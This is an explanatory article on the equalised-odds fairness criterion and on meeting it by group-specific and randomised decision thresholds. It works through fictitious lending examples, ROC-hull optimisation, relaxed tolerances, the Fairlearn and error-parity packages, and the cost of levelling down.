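# Equalised odds by group-specific decision thresholds, and its limits with small or imbalanced data

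## Equalised odds and the idea of adjusting decisions after training

Equalised odds is a statistical fairness criterion for automated yes-or-no decisions. It requires that people with the same true outcome have the same chance of a "yes", whatever group they belong to. A lender, for instance, would have to approve the same share of reliable borrowers among women as among men, and the same share of unreliable borrowers. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed the criterion in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, along with a way to meet it without retraining the model. The developer changes only the cut-off at which the model's output becomes a decision, setting a separate cut-off for each group.

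The model is usually a classifier, a program that finds patterns in past cases with known results and uses them to predict the result of a new case. Classifiers often make more mistakes for some groups than for others. Hardt (2016) gave one reason in *Equality of Opportunity in Machine Learning*, the Google research blog post that announced the method. Accuracy generally rises with the amount of training data, so a classifier will probably make more mistakes for a group that has little data and differs from everyone else in ways that matter for the prediction. A lender's model might flag too many members of such a group as likely defaulters even though they pay their loans back.

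### One threshold, two groups

Suppose a bank has lent money to 1,200 people and knows who repaid. Its model had given each borrower a score between 0 and 100, where a higher score means repayment is more likely. The borrowers fall into two protected groups, defined by an attribute such as race, sex or age. Researchers write A for the attribute, so the groups here are called B and C. The figures are fictitious.

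| Score | Group C, repaid | Group C, defaulted | Group B, repaid | Group B, defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 70 | 608 | 32 | 38 | 2 |
| 60 to 70 | 112 | 28 | 40 | 10 |
| 50 to 60 | 54 | 36 | 30 | 20 |
| Below 50 | 26 | 104 | 12 | 48 |
| All | 800 | 200 | 120 | 80 |

Suppose the bank approves everyone who scores above a threshold of 60. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of people with a positive outcome, here repayment, who get a "yes". It is 90% in group C (720 of 800 repayers) and 65% in group B (78 of 120). The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people with a negative outcome, here default, who get a "yes". It is 30% in group C (60 of 200 defaulters) and 15% in group B (12 of 80). The base rate is the share of a group whose true outcome is positive, so it does not depend on the threshold. It is 80% in group C and 60% in group B.

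The bank applies the same standard to everyone, but a group B borrower who would repay is three and a half times as likely to be refused as one in group C (35% against 10%). The bank's mistakes tend to be wrongful refusals in group B and wrongful approvals in group C.

Real credit scores show a similar pattern. Hardt and colleagues examined 301,536 American scores from 2003, with race as the protected attribute. They counted people as defaulters if they failed to pay a debt for at least 90 days on one or more accounts in the following 18 to 24 months. Among borrowers who did not default, black borrowers were much less likely to qualify under a single cut-off than white or Asian borrowers.

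In risk models, "positive" often refers to the bad outcome, such as default, which swaps the meanings of "false positive" and "false negative". Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan call this a frequent source of confusion in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning. Here "positive" always means the outcome that supports a "yes".

### Equalised odds and equal opportunity

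Write Y for the true outcome, with 1 for positive, and Ŷ for the decision, with 1 for "yes". Hardt and colleagues define equalised odds as the independence of Ŷ and A conditional on Y. In other words, once an observer knows whether a person will repay, learning the person's group does not help the observer guess the decision. With yes-or-no outcomes the definition comes down to

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a′), for y = 0 and y = 1,

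for every pair of groups a and a′. At y = 1 the equation makes the TPRs equal, and at y = 0 the FPRs.

Equal opportunity keeps only the equation for y = 1. It suits decisions in which a "yes" is a benefit, such as lending, where people who would repay should have an equal chance of getting a loan. It does not restrict how the lender treats those who would default. The bank in the example can reach equal opportunity by lowering group B's threshold to 50. It then approves 108 of the group's 120 repayers, or 90%, the same rate as in group C. But it also approves 32 of the 80 defaulters, or 40%, compared with 30% in group C, so equalised odds still fails.

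The equalised-odds gap, which is the larger of the between-group differences in TPR and FPR, measures how badly the rule fails. The gap was 25 percentage points under the shared threshold and is 10 points now. Taking the larger difference prevents a difference in one rate from cancelling a difference in the other. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) instead writes equalised odds as an average of the two signed differences, which should be near zero. By that formula, a rule could pass with a TPR ten points higher in one group and an FPR ten points lower in the same group.

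Perfect prediction always satisfies both criteria, because every group then has a TPR of 100% and an FPR of zero. An outsider can also check the criteria without seeing the model. The people in one group who share an outcome, such as the 80 defaulters in group B, form a cell. With two groups, the check needs only eight numbers, the counts of approvals and refusals in each of the four cells.

### What the proposal was a reply to

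Hardt worked at Google, Price at the University of Texas at Austin and Srebro at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago. A White House working group warned in 2014 that discrimination can be an inadvertent result of the way organisations use large data sets, and a later White House report called for "equal opportunity by design". Hardt, Price and Srebro wrote that, despite this demand, machine learning lacked a vetted method for avoiding discrimination. According to *Classification*, researchers in educational testing already knew similar criteria in the 1960s and 1970s.

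Hardt and colleagues reject the obvious remedy of deleting the protected attribute from the data, known as "fairness through unawareness", because of redundant encodings, which are other features that reveal the attribute. *Classification* gives the example of visiting pinterest.com, which once had a small statistical correlation with being female in the United States. One such signal predicts gender poorly, but a browsing history contains many, and together they can predict it well. A model trained without the attribute can therefore infer it from the other features and end up computing essentially the same function as a model trained with it.

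Unawareness also does not help the applicants who would have repaid but were refused, since the bank already applied one threshold without looking at anybody's group. The problem can also arise when base rates are equal. Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt simulate two groups that are equally likely to repay but have slightly different score distributions in *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, an interactive companion to the 2016 paper. The most profitable shared threshold gives one group fewer loans and puts its good payers at a disadvantage.

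Demographic parity, the most popular alternative at the time, requires the same share of "yes" decisions in every group, regardless of outcomes. With the shared threshold, the bank approves 78% of group C and 45% of group B, so it would have to approve another 66 people in group B. Hardt and colleagues, following earlier work by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, object that the criterion doesn't restrict which people are approved. The bank could select carefully in group C and approve 156 people from group B at random. The approval rates would match, but about 62 of the 156 would default. This can happen unintentionally when the bank has little or no training data on group B.

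They also object that demographic parity rules out perfect prediction wherever base rates differ. A lender with perfect foresight would approve 80% of group C and 60% of group B, which would break the rule. Hardt gives a medical example. Heart failure is substantially more common in men than in women, so a model that had to predict it equally often in both would make mistakes. Defenders of the criterion hold that all groups have an equal claim to a good such as a job, and Wattenberg and colleagues accept that it may be the right goal in some contexts. But it is a poor guide to whether a model makes more errors for some groups than for others.

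A score is calibrated within each group if, in each group, 80% of the members who receive a score of 0.8 turn out positive, and likewise for every other value. In both of the bank's groups, 95% of the borrowers in the top band repaid, followed by 80%, 60% and 20% in the lower bands, so the bank's score is calibrated once the four bands are relabelled with these probabilities. Group B's repayers still fare worse because they tend to have lower scores. Only 32% of them score above 70, compared with 76% of group C's repayers. Calibration and equal error rates generally conflict in this way when base rates differ.

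Ordinary training also tends to produce calibration, provided that the model can detect group membership. In *Classification*, Barocas and colleagues report training a standard model, a random forest, to predict income from census data for California, Texas and Florida. Without any intervention, its scores were close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups.

### The ROC curve

Lowering the threshold approves more repayers but also more defaulters. The ROC curve (for "receiver operating characteristic", a term from signal processing) shows this trade-off by plotting the TPR against the FPR for every threshold on a given score. A threshold so high that nobody passes gives the bottom left corner of the plot, and one so low that everyone passes gives the top right. With a good score, the curve rises steeply at first, because the first people to pass as the threshold falls are nearly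 all repayers, and then flattens out. It therefore bows towards the top left corner, which represents perfect prediction. Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it (AUC), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative. Deciding by lottery gives a straight diagonal line and an AUC of one half.

Each group has its own curve. At thresholds of 70, 60 and 50, group C has FPRs of 16%, 30% and 48% and TPRs of 76%, 90% and 97%. Group B has FPRs of 2.5%, 15% and 40% and TPRs of 32%, 65% and 90%. A shared threshold therefore puts the groups at different points in the square. If group C's threshold stays at 60 and group B's is lowered to 50, both groups have a TPR of 90%, but group B's FPR is ten points higher. This satisfies equal opportunity, which requires the groups' points to be at the same height, but not equalised odds,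 which requires the points to coincide.

With straight lines between the points, group B's curve runs below group C's from an FPR of about 12% onwards, so changing only group B's threshold cannot bring it to group C's point at 30% FPR and 90% TPR. The bank has to change group C's threshold as well, and may have to choose between thresholds at random to give both groups the same rates.

A lower curve means that the score separates the group's repayers from its defaulters less well, not that fewer people in the group repay. Hardt and colleagues found that scores in the American credit data were most accurate for white borrowers. According to the counts in *Classification*, these borrowers made up about three quarters of the people with both a score and a known outcome.

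### Data, training or decisions

A developer who finds unequal error rates can change the data, the training or the decisions. Pre-processing changes the training data, for example by giving some records more weight than others. Any learning algorithm can then use the changed data, but Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, warns that changing it can destroy legitimate predictive patterns.

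Fair training, which most of the literature calls in-processing, adds a fairness constraint or penalty to the learning step. In adversarial debiasing, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018, a second model is trained to predict the protected attribute from the first model's predictions, and the training procedure penalises the first model whenever the second succeeds. Ferrara says fair training typically gives the best balance of accuracy and fairness. Barocas and colleagues say only that it can lead to the highest utility, and add that it needs access to the raw data and the training pipeline and is usually specific to particular kinds of model. Most research has focused on fair training. A 2024 review of 341 studies by Hort and colleagues, cited by Benítez-Peña and colleagues, lists 212 publications on fair training, 123 on pre-processing and 56 on post-processing, with some overlap.

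Post-processing changes the decisions without changing the data or the model. Group-specific thresholds are among its most widely used forms, according to *CAFP* (2026), which proposes a different one. Post-processing is useful to a bank or hospital that has bought its model from a vendor, because the customer can't reweight the training data or add a penalty to the training but can still choose how to use the scores. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, describes the usual obstacles to changing the model, such as a vendor that retrains on its own schedule or an interface that returns predictions without showing how the model was built. Wattenberg and colleagues call this lack of control over the scoring system "a common case".

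To set the thresholds, the customer needs an adjustment set, which is a collection of past cases with a score, a group and a known outcome for each. After that, it needs only the score and group of each new applicant. Aggregate counts like those in the table are enough to set the thresholds, so the bank could do this without exposing individual records.

Hardt and colleagues recommended improving the features and collecting more data first, and using this kind of post-processing only when that is no longer an option. They also set sampling error aside, arguing that samples can be used to estimate the necessary rates very accurately when the groups and outcomes are reasonably well balanced. A bank whose smaller group contains 80 defaulters, 12 of them above the threshold, cannot assume that its estimates will be that accurate.

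## How the adjusted classifier is computed

The adjustment computes a new decision from the model's output and the person's group. Hardt and colleagues call this decision a derived predictor, Ỹ, and define it as one that may depend only on the score R, the protected attribute A and chance. If the model gives only a yes-or-no decision Ŷ, then Ŷ replaces R. A borrower's income or job history can therefore affect the new decision only through the model's original output.

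A classifier can satisfy equalised odds without making good decisions. For example, a bank's TPR and FPR are both 100% in every group if it approves everyone, and both 0% if it refuses everyone. The task is to find the derived predictor with the lowest expected loss among those that satisfy equalised odds. Here ℓ(1, 0) is the loss from a "yes" to someone with a negative outcome, and ℓ(0, 1) is the loss from a "no" to someone with a positive outcome. Correct decisions have zero loss.

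### Adjusting yes-or-no decisions

A developer who has only Ŷ can do just two things in each group: turn some "yes" decisions into "no", and turn some "no" decisions into "yes". With two groups, four probabilities describe every possible adjustment. Each group a has a pair of them:

αₐ = Pr(Ỹ = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a)

βₐ = Pr(Ỹ = 1 | Ŷ = 0, A = a)

So α is the chance that a "yes" stands, and β is the chance that a "no" becomes a "yes". The new rates, marked with a prime, follow from the old ones:

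FPR′ₐ = αₐ · FPRₐ + βₐ · (1 − FPRₐ)

TPR′ₐ = αₐ · TPRₐ + βₐ · (1 − TPRₐ)

For someone in group a whose true outcome is negative, the model predicts "yes" with probability FPRₐ, and the adjusted classifier keeps that "yes" with probability αₐ. If the model predicts "no" instead, the adjusted classifier changes it to "yes" with probability βₐ. The second line follows from the same reasoning for people with a positive outcome.

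Setting α and β to 0 or 1 produces four rules: refuse everyone, keep every decision, reverse every decision, or approve everyone. On a plot of TPR against FPR, these rules are the corners of a polygon. Values of α and β between 0 and 1 give the points inside the polygon, and no adjustment can reach a point outside it.

Equalised odds requires both groups to end up at the same point, so that point must lie in both polygons. At least some points always do, because every polygon contains the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), which represents lotteries that ignore the person altogether. The cheapest common point solves this problem:

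minimise Σₐ [ℓ(1, 0) · Pr(A = a, Y = 0) · FPR′ₐ + ℓ(0, 1) · Pr(A = a, Y = 1) · (1 − TPR′ₐ)]

subject to FPR′₀ = FPR′₁, TPR′₀ = TPR′₁, and every α and β between 0 and 1.

The loss and the constraints are linear in the four unknowns, so this is a linear programme, which standard software can solve almost instantly. The developer can compute every coefficient from the eight counts of approvals and refusals. Each extra group adds two unknowns and another polygon.

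### A worked example

Suppose a classifier has an FPR of 0.2 and a TPR of 0.8 in group 0, and an FPR of 0.3 and a TPR of 0.6 in group 1. The base rate is 50% in both groups, and both kinds of error cost the same. The polygons have these corners, with the FPR first:

| Rule | α | β | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Keep every decision | 1 | 0 | (0.2, 0.8) | (0.3, 0.6) |
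| Reverse every decision | 0 | 1 | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.7, 0.4) |
| Approve everyone | 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

Group 1's polygon lies entirely inside group 0's, so the common points are those of group 1's polygon. The expected loss is linear, so it reaches its minimum at one of the polygon's four corners. If both kinds of error count equally and the base rate is 50%, the share of wrong decisions is half the FPR plus half of 1 − TPR. This share is 50% at (0, 0) and (1, 1), 65% at (0.7, 0.4) and 35% at (0.3, 0.6), so the best common point is (0.3, 0.6).

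Group 1 is already there, so its decisions stay as they are (α₁ = 1 and β₁ = 0). Group 0 has to move from (0.2, 0.8) to (0.3, 0.6), which gives two equations:

0.2α₀ + 0.8β₀ = 0.3

0.8α₀ + 0.2β₀ = 0.6

Adding the two equations gives α₀ + β₀ = 0.9, and subtracting the first from the second gives α₀ − β₀ = 0.5. So α₀ = 0.7 and β₀ = 0.2. In group 0, the adjusted classifier keeps a "yes" with probability 0.7 and changes a "no" to a "yes" with probability 0.2.

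In a hypothetical group 0 of 1,000 people, 500 are positive. The original classifier approves 400 of the positives and 100 of the negatives, so it makes 200 mistakes. The adjusted classifier keeps 280 of the 400 correct approvals and 70 of the 100 wrong ones. It also approves 20 of the 100 positives and 80 of the 400 negatives that the original classifier rejected. Group 0 then has 300 approved positives and 150 approved negatives, which is a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 30%. Mistakes rise to 350, so accuracy falls from 80% to 65%.

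Accuracy in group 1 stays at 65%. The better-off group does worse, and the worse-off group does no better than before. Fairlearn, an open-source project that maintains a Python library for measuring and reducing unfairness, calls this "leveling down", a term from philosophy.

*Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (Jiang and Dobriban, 2025) shows that flipping decisions is mathematically equivalent to sometimes replacing the classifier with a coin toss. With probability λ, the rule ignores the classifier and returns "yes" with probability p. For group 0, the paper's formulas give λ = 0.5 and p = 0.4. This makes the loss easier to see, because only half of the group's members receive a real prediction, and the other half receive a random decision that is "yes" 40% of the time. An original "yes" stays "yes" with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7, as before.

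The calculation did not use the relative sizes of the groups. Once both groups must have the same true and false positive rates, the loss of accuracy depends only on those rates and the overall base rate. Group 0 would lose the same 15 points of accuracy even if group 1 made up 1% of the population.

Equal opportunity drops the constraint on the FPRs, so the adjustment reduces accuracy less. The developer could leave group 1 alone and change a quarter of group 0's "yes" decisions to "no". Both groups would then have a TPR of 60%. Group 0's FPR would fall to 15%, and its accuracy would be 72.5%. The developer would still have to choose which decisions to change at random, because a yes-or-no output doesn't distinguish a strong "yes" from a weak one.

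### Adjusting scores

A score distinguishes strong cases from weak ones, so the developer can move the threshold instead of flipping decisions without regard to the strength of each case. Moving the threshold changes the decisions of the people closest to it. Hardt and colleagues therefore expect adjusting the score to work better than adjusting the decisions.

Equalised odds requires the groups' points to coincide, so plain thresholds can satisfy it only where the groups' ROC curves meet. All ROC curves meet at (0, 0) and (1, 1), where the model is useless. They may not meet anywhere else, and any other meeting point may be a poor trade-off between false positives and false negatives.

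The groups' ROC curves can coincide along their whole length even when the scores are biased. Hardt and colleagues construct an example in which the score equals a fair score plus a fixed amount that depends on the group. A shared threshold treats the groups differently, but shifting one group's threshold by the right amount removes the bias at every point on the curve, without randomisation. Group-specific thresholds can therefore correct scores that are too low for one group, but not scores that are less informative for one group, because no choice of threshold raises a group's ROC curve.

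The bank in the earlier example has the second problem. If borrowers are spread evenly within each score band, the ROC curves are straight between the known points. The curves for groups B and C then cross only once between the end points, at an FPR of 12% and a TPR of 57%. The bank could reach that point with a threshold of about 62 for group B and about 78 for group C. This would satisfy equalised odds, but the bank would refuse 43% of the people who would have repaid.

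### The feasible set and the objective

Mixing thresholds at random gives the bank more options. If it uses one threshold for a randomly chosen 70% of applicants and another for the rest, its TPR and FPR are weighted averages of the rates at the two thresholds, so the result lies on the straight line between the two points on the plot. All such mixtures fill the ROC hull, the region between the diagonal and the ROC curve, with any dents in the curve bridged by straight lines. Hardt and colleagues leave out the points below the diagonal, which are worse than guessing. In the special case of a yes-or-no classifier, the curve has a single point between the end points, and the hull is the upper half of the polygon described above.

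The feasible set for equalised odds is the intersection of all the groups' hulls. If the groups' curves are concave, its upper boundary follows whichever curve is lowest at each FPR. For the bank, the boundary follows group C's curve up to an FPR of 12% and group B's curve after that. Its corners are (0, 0), (0.12, 0.57), (0.15, 0.65), (0.40, 0.90) and (1, 1).

To choose among these points, the bank needs to know how common each outcome is as well as what each error costs. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, write the objective as

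minimise ℓ(1, 0) · p₀ · γ₀ + ℓ(0, 1) · p₁ · (1 − γ₁),

where γ₀ is the common FPR, γ₁ is the common TPR, and p₀ and p₁ are the shares of the whole population with a negative and a positive outcome.

Suppose lending to a defaulter costs the bank three times as much as refusing a repayer. Without a fairness constraint, the cheapest rule is the shared threshold of 60 that the bank already uses. Among borrowers who score between 60 and 70, 80% repay, so refusing them costs more than approving them. Among those who score between 50 and 60, only 60% repay, so refusing them is cheaper. If refusing one repayer costs one unit, the shared threshold costs 338 units over the 1,200 borrowers.

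Of those borrowers, 280 defaulted and 920 repaid, so p₀ is about 23% and p₁ about 77%. At the corner (0.40, 0.90), the bank approves 40% of the defaulters and refuses 10% of the repayers, which costs 3 × 112 + 92 = 428 units. The corner (0.15, 0.65) costs 448 and (0.12, 0.57) costs 496. Approving everyone costs 840, and refusing everyone costs 920. The best common point is therefore an FPR of 40% and a TPR of 90%.

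The 2016 paper's formula for scores omits p₀ and p₁, which is harmless only if the two outcomes are equally common or the costs already account for the difference. In the bank's case, minimising 3γ₀ + (1 − γ₁) would lead to (0.12, 0.57), the costliest of the three corners between the end points. The bank would be far too cautious because the formula would weight the rare defaulters as if they were as numerous as the repayers.

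Hardt and colleagues suggest finding the best point by ternary search. As the common point moves along the upper boundary, the loss first falls and then rises. The search compares the loss at two points on the boundary, discards the stretch between the point with the higher loss and the nearer end, and repeats until the remaining stretch is very short.

### Two thresholds and a coin flip

A plain threshold of 50 puts group B at the chosen point, but no plain threshold does this for group C because the point lies inside its hull. At an FPR of 40%, group C's curve has a TPR of almost 94%, which the bank has to lower to 90%.

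Hardt and colleagues show that two thresholds are always enough to reach a point inside a hull. The developer draws a straight line through the target point and finds the two points where it meets the ROC curve, one on either side of the target. Each of these points corresponds to a threshold. People who score above the higher threshold always get a "yes", and those who score below the lower one always get a "no". Anyone in between gets a "yes" or "no" at random, and the probability of a "yes" depends on where the target lies between the two meeting points.

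One suitable line for group C meets the curve at thresholds of 70 and about 46, and the target lies two thirds of the way from the first point to the second. The bank approves all 640 borrowers who score above 70, of whom 608 repay. It gives each of the 240 borrowers who score between 46 and 70 a two-in-three chance of a loan. These borrowers include 168 repayers and 72 defaulters, so the bank approves 112 of the repayers and 48 of the defaulters on average. Across group C, it therefore approves an average of 720 of the 800 repayers and 80 of the 200 defaulters. This gives a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 40%, the same as in group B.

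Many other lines pass through the target, and each gives a different lottery. The bank could approve everyone in group C who scores above about 61 and give everyone else in the group a one-in-six chance. The TPR, the FPR and the bank's costs would be the same. But people with scores in the sixties would nearly all get loans, while some people with the lowest scores would get loans by luck. Compared with the original threshold of 60, the two-in-three lottery changes about 113 of group C's 1,000 decisions, and the one-in-six lottery changes about 53.

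These lotteries satisfy equalised odds equally well, so the developer needs another reason to choose one. Jiang and Dobriban choose the mixture that minimises the expected number of decisions changed by the randomisation. They also argue that the 2016 procedure limits the points a classifier can reach, because it treats flipped decisions and thresholds separately. That is true of the version for yes-or-no decisions, which has only one threshold, but the randomised thresholds in the 2016 paper can already reach every point in each hull.

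### Why equal opportunity needs no coin flip

Equal opportunity requires only that the groups' points be at the same height on the plot, meaning that the groups have the same TPR. Lowering a group's threshold from the top of the scale to the bottom raises its TPR from 0 to 100%. If the ROC curve is continuous, the TPR passes through every value in between. Each group then has a threshold that gives exactly any TPR the bank chooses, so no lottery is necessary.

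If the curves have no dents, those thresholds are also the best way to reach the target, because no mixture can give a lower FPR at the same TPR. A score that ranks people correctly by their chance of a positive outcome has no dents in its curve. Where a curve has a dent, mixing the thresholds on either side of it would be slightly better than using the single threshold inside it.

The developer still has to choose the common TPR. Hardt and colleagues show that the total cost is a convex function of it, so ternary search works here too. For the bank, the best value is 90%, with thresholds of 60 for group C and 50 for group B. The cost is 368 units, compared with 428 for equalised odds.

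Curves computed from real data rise in steps. If a group has 50 positives in the adjustment set, each step is at least two percentage points, so an exact match between groups may still require randomising some predictions. In an example in Fairlearn's user guide, a model predicts whether diabetes patients will return to hospital, and the developer asks for equal TPRs for women and men. Women who score above 0.110 get a positive prediction, and women who score between 0.096 and 0.110 get one with a probability of about 37%. Predictions for men involve almost no randomness. A developer who can tolerate a small difference between groups could round to the nearest threshold instead.

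### Allowing a small gap

A small tolerance can also remove the coin flips from equalised odds. Cruz and Hardt allow the groups' TPRs to differ by up to r, and likewise their FPRs, so the equalised-odds gap may be at most r. Each group a now has its own point, with an FPR of γ₀(a) and a TPR of γ₁(a). The problem becomes:

minimise ℓ(1, 0) · p₀ · γ₀ + ℓ(0, 1) · p₁ · (1 − γ₁)

subject to

- (γ₀(a), γ₁(a)) lies in the ROC hull of group a, for every group a
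- |γ₀(a) − γ₀(b)| ≤ r and |γ₁(a) − γ₁(b)| ≤ r, for every pair of groups a and b
- γ₀ = Σₐ Pr(A = a | Y = 0) · γ₀(a) and γ₁ = Σₐ Pr(A = a | Y = 1) · γ₁(a)

The last line defines the overall FPR and TPR as averages over the groups, weighted by each group's share of the negatives for FPR and of the positives for TPR. Group sizes therefore matter again when r is above zero, and larger groups have more influence on where the points end up.

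This is also a linear programme. With a finite adjustment set, each hull is a polygon, and a point lies inside the polygon if it satisfies one linear inequality for each edge. Each absolute value adds two more inequalities. There are two main unknowns per group, so the problem stays small even with many groups.

Setting r to zero forces every group to the same point. That point can usually lie on the edge of only one group's hull, so every other group loses accuracy because some of its decisions must be randomised. With a positive r, each group can stay on the edge of its own hull if the points are close enough together. Cruz and Hardt show an example with several groups in which setting r to 0.05 moves every group to the edge of its hull.

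The same tolerance, r = 0.05, works for the bank. The solution leaves group C's threshold at 60 and sets group B's at 52. Group C then has an FPR of 30% and a TPR of 90%, and group B has 35% and 85%. Each point is on its group's own ROC curve, so no loan decision is randomised. Even a tolerance of three percentage points would be enough, with somewhat lower thresholds in group C.

| Rule | Group C: FPR, TPR | Group B: FPR, TPR | Largest gap | Cost |
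|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared threshold of 60 | 30%, 90% | 15%, 65% | 25 points | 338 |
| Gap of at most 5 points | 30%, 90% | 35%, 85% | 5 points | 362 |
| Equal opportunity | 30%, 90% | 40%, 90% | 10 points | 368 |
| Equalised odds with a coin flip | 40%, 90% | 40%, 90% | 0 | 428 |
| Equalised odds with plain thresholds | 12%, 57% | 12%, 57% | 0 | 496 |

In these invented figures, most of the extra cost of equalised odds comes from closing the last five points of the gap, but this need not hold for other data. If one group's curve lies far below another's, a tolerance of five points may leave most of the randomisation in place. Some randomisation can also remain at the edge of a hull. For example, if the bank knew only which of the four bands each borrower was in, it couldn't set a threshold of 52 and would have to approve 80% of the group B borrowers in the band from 50 to 60 by lottery.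 Such a lottery affects only people near the threshold.

Some methods allow a small gap without using group thresholds. In *Post-Hoc Bias Scoring is Optimal for Fair Classification*, Chen, Klochkov and Liu (2023) compute how much reversing each person's decision would change the gap, relative to the model's confidence in the original decision. They then reverse the decisions with the most favourable trade-off. Their rule uses the person's features to estimate group membership, so it is not a derived predictor in Hardt and colleagues' sense.

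### Software

Two open-source Python packages implement the procedure for scores. Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer class takes a model, a fairness constraint and an objective. Fairlearn's current documentation lists two objectives for equalised odds. Ordinary accuracy counts all errors equally. Balanced accuracy averages the rates of correct decisions among positives and among negatives, so it ignores how common the two outcomes are. With either objective, the bank couldn't enter its three-to-one costs directly.

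ThresholdOptimizer goes through a grid of FPR values, 1,000 by default, and finds the lowest of the groups' curves at each one. It then picks the point with the best overall value of the objective. A group whose curve is higher than the chosen point has to come down to it, and Fairlearn achieves this by mixing in a coin that ignores the score. The chance of a "yes" for a given person is

c · p_ignore + (1 − p_ignore) · (p0 · [score passes threshold 0] + p1 · [score passes threshold 1]),

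where each bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The probability p_ignore determines how often the coin replaces the score, and c is the coin's chance of a "yes".

The user guide applies this to the hospital data with race as the protected attribute. For Asian patients, p_ignore is about 0.45 and c is 0.51. An Asian patient with the lowest score has a 23% chance of a positive prediction, and one with the highest score has only a 78% chance. For patients in the category "Other", p_ignore is zero. Fairlearn's maintainers warn that a fixed chance of a "yes" regardless of the features is unacceptable in some applications, and that users need to consider carefully whether the method is suitable.

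ThresholdOptimizer cannot compute the relaxed version of equalised odds. Version 0.13.0, released in October 2025 according to piwheels' *fairlearn* page, added a tolerance setting for the other constraints, including equal opportunity. The latest release is version 0.14.0, from June 2026, and the current documentation still excludes equalised odds from this setting. The program stops with an error if a user sets a tolerance for equalised odds.

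The error-parity package, which Cruz and Hardt published with their paper, fills this gap. Its class RelaxedThresholdOptimizer computes each group's ROC curve and hull, passes the optimisation problem to a general-purpose solver, and builds a classifier for each group that achieves the solution. According to PyPI's *error-parity* page, the package supports equalised odds, equal opportunity, equal FPRs and demographic parity, each with a tolerance r. The default tolerance is zero, so users must set a positive value to get the relaxed version. The package's *Using the RelaxedThresholdOptimizer* page also documents separate costs for false positives and false negatives, so the bank could enter its own.

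The package uses the equalised-odds gap by default, but the user can choose the sum of the absolute differences in TPR and FPR instead. A limit of 0.10 on this sum corresponds to a limit of 0.05 on the average of the two differences, a measure that other fairness tools report.

To reach a point inside a hull, error-parity makes some decisions at random, ignoring the score, much as Fairlearn does. Its *Source code for error_parity.classifiers* shows that it mixes two neighbouring thresholds with a random classifier that has the target FPR. For group C, the package would apply thresholds about 93% of the time and otherwise approve 40% of applicants regardless of their scores, so a borrower with a perfect score would have a 4% chance of refusal. Under the two-threshold rule in the 2016 paper, with thresholds of 70 and 46, that borrower would always get the loan. A developer who uses either package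 should check which applicants could have their decisions made at random, as well as whether the error rates match.

Both packages treat the rates in the adjustment set as the true rates, so an "exact" solution is exact only for the people in that set.

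## What equal error rates cost, and who bears the cost

Under equalised odds, all groups have the same true positive rate and false positive rate (FPR), and the point these rates define can't lie above any group's ROC curve. Hardt and colleagues call the resulting limit the pointwise minimum of the groups' curves, meaning the lowest curve at each FPR. The group that the score predicts worst at a given FPR therefore sets the limit for every group, however few members it has. Adding another group can lower the limit but never raise it, and when a small group sets the limit, it may partly reflect noise.

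At the bank's common point, for example, about 30 of group C's repayers are refused loans that their own group's curve would have allowed at the same FPR. This happens because the score is less informative about group B. Small, Sokol and colleagues (2024), in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*, found the same pattern when they reanalysed the American credit scores. The Hispanic group's curve was lowest at the point they chose, so Hispanic borrowers kept a plain threshold, while lotteries brought the white, black and Asian groups down to the same rates.

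### The price in the credit data

Hardt and colleagues estimated the cost to a lender from the same 2003 scores, which cover Asian, black, Hispanic and white borrowers. They assumed that the lender breaks even on borrowers who have an 82% chance of not defaulting. A loan to a defaulter then costs about 4.6 times as much as refusing a non-defaulter (82/18). Across all borrowers, the break-even rate corresponds to a score of 620, a common cut-off for prime-rate loans. They compared five rules:

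| Rule | What the lender does | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | Sets each group's most profitable threshold | 100% |
| Race-blind | Uses one threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | Approves the same share of non-defaulters in each group | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | Also approves the same share of defaulters in each group | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | Approves the same share of each group | 69.8% |

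Equal opportunity costs 7.2% of the maximum profit, and equalised odds costs almost three times as much. Under equal opportunity, the lender can still use the score's greater accuracy for white borrowers to turn away more white defaulters, but equalised odds prevents this. It also makes the lender more cautious, so non-defaulters in every group bear some of the cost because they find it slightly harder to get a loan.

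These percentages are more reliable for ranking the rules than for estimating what a real lender would lose. The study counted people as defaulting if they defaulted on any of their accounts. At the 620 cut-off, 18% of people did, but the chance of default on an individual new loan was only about 2%. Hardt and colleagues chose the broader definition because it shows the difference between the two criteria more clearly. They also treated the sample as the whole population, so the profits include no loss from badly estimated thresholds.

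### Levelling down

In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue that many fairness methods level down, making the better-off group worse off without helping anyone else. They imagine a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than white patients. A clinic can flag more Black patients for follow-up until the false alarms become unacceptable. If a gap remains, the clinic can close it only by flagging fewer white patients.

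Suppose, for example, that the system catches 85% of future cancers in white patients and 65% in Black patients, and the clinic can raise the lower figure only to 75%. Equal opportunity would then require it to lower the rate for white patients to 75% too. The system would miss another 100 of every 1,000 white patients who will develop cancer, and this reduction would not help any Black patient.

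Mittelstadt and colleagues trace the problem to what the criteria leave unspecified. Equal opportunity requires equal TPRs but does not set their level, so developers usually pick the level that gives the best accuracy. Changing uncertain decisions near the threshold loses the least accuracy, and both groups have some of these. Lowering the better-off group's TPR while raising the worse-off group's therefore usually loses less accuracy than raising the worse-off group's TPR to match.

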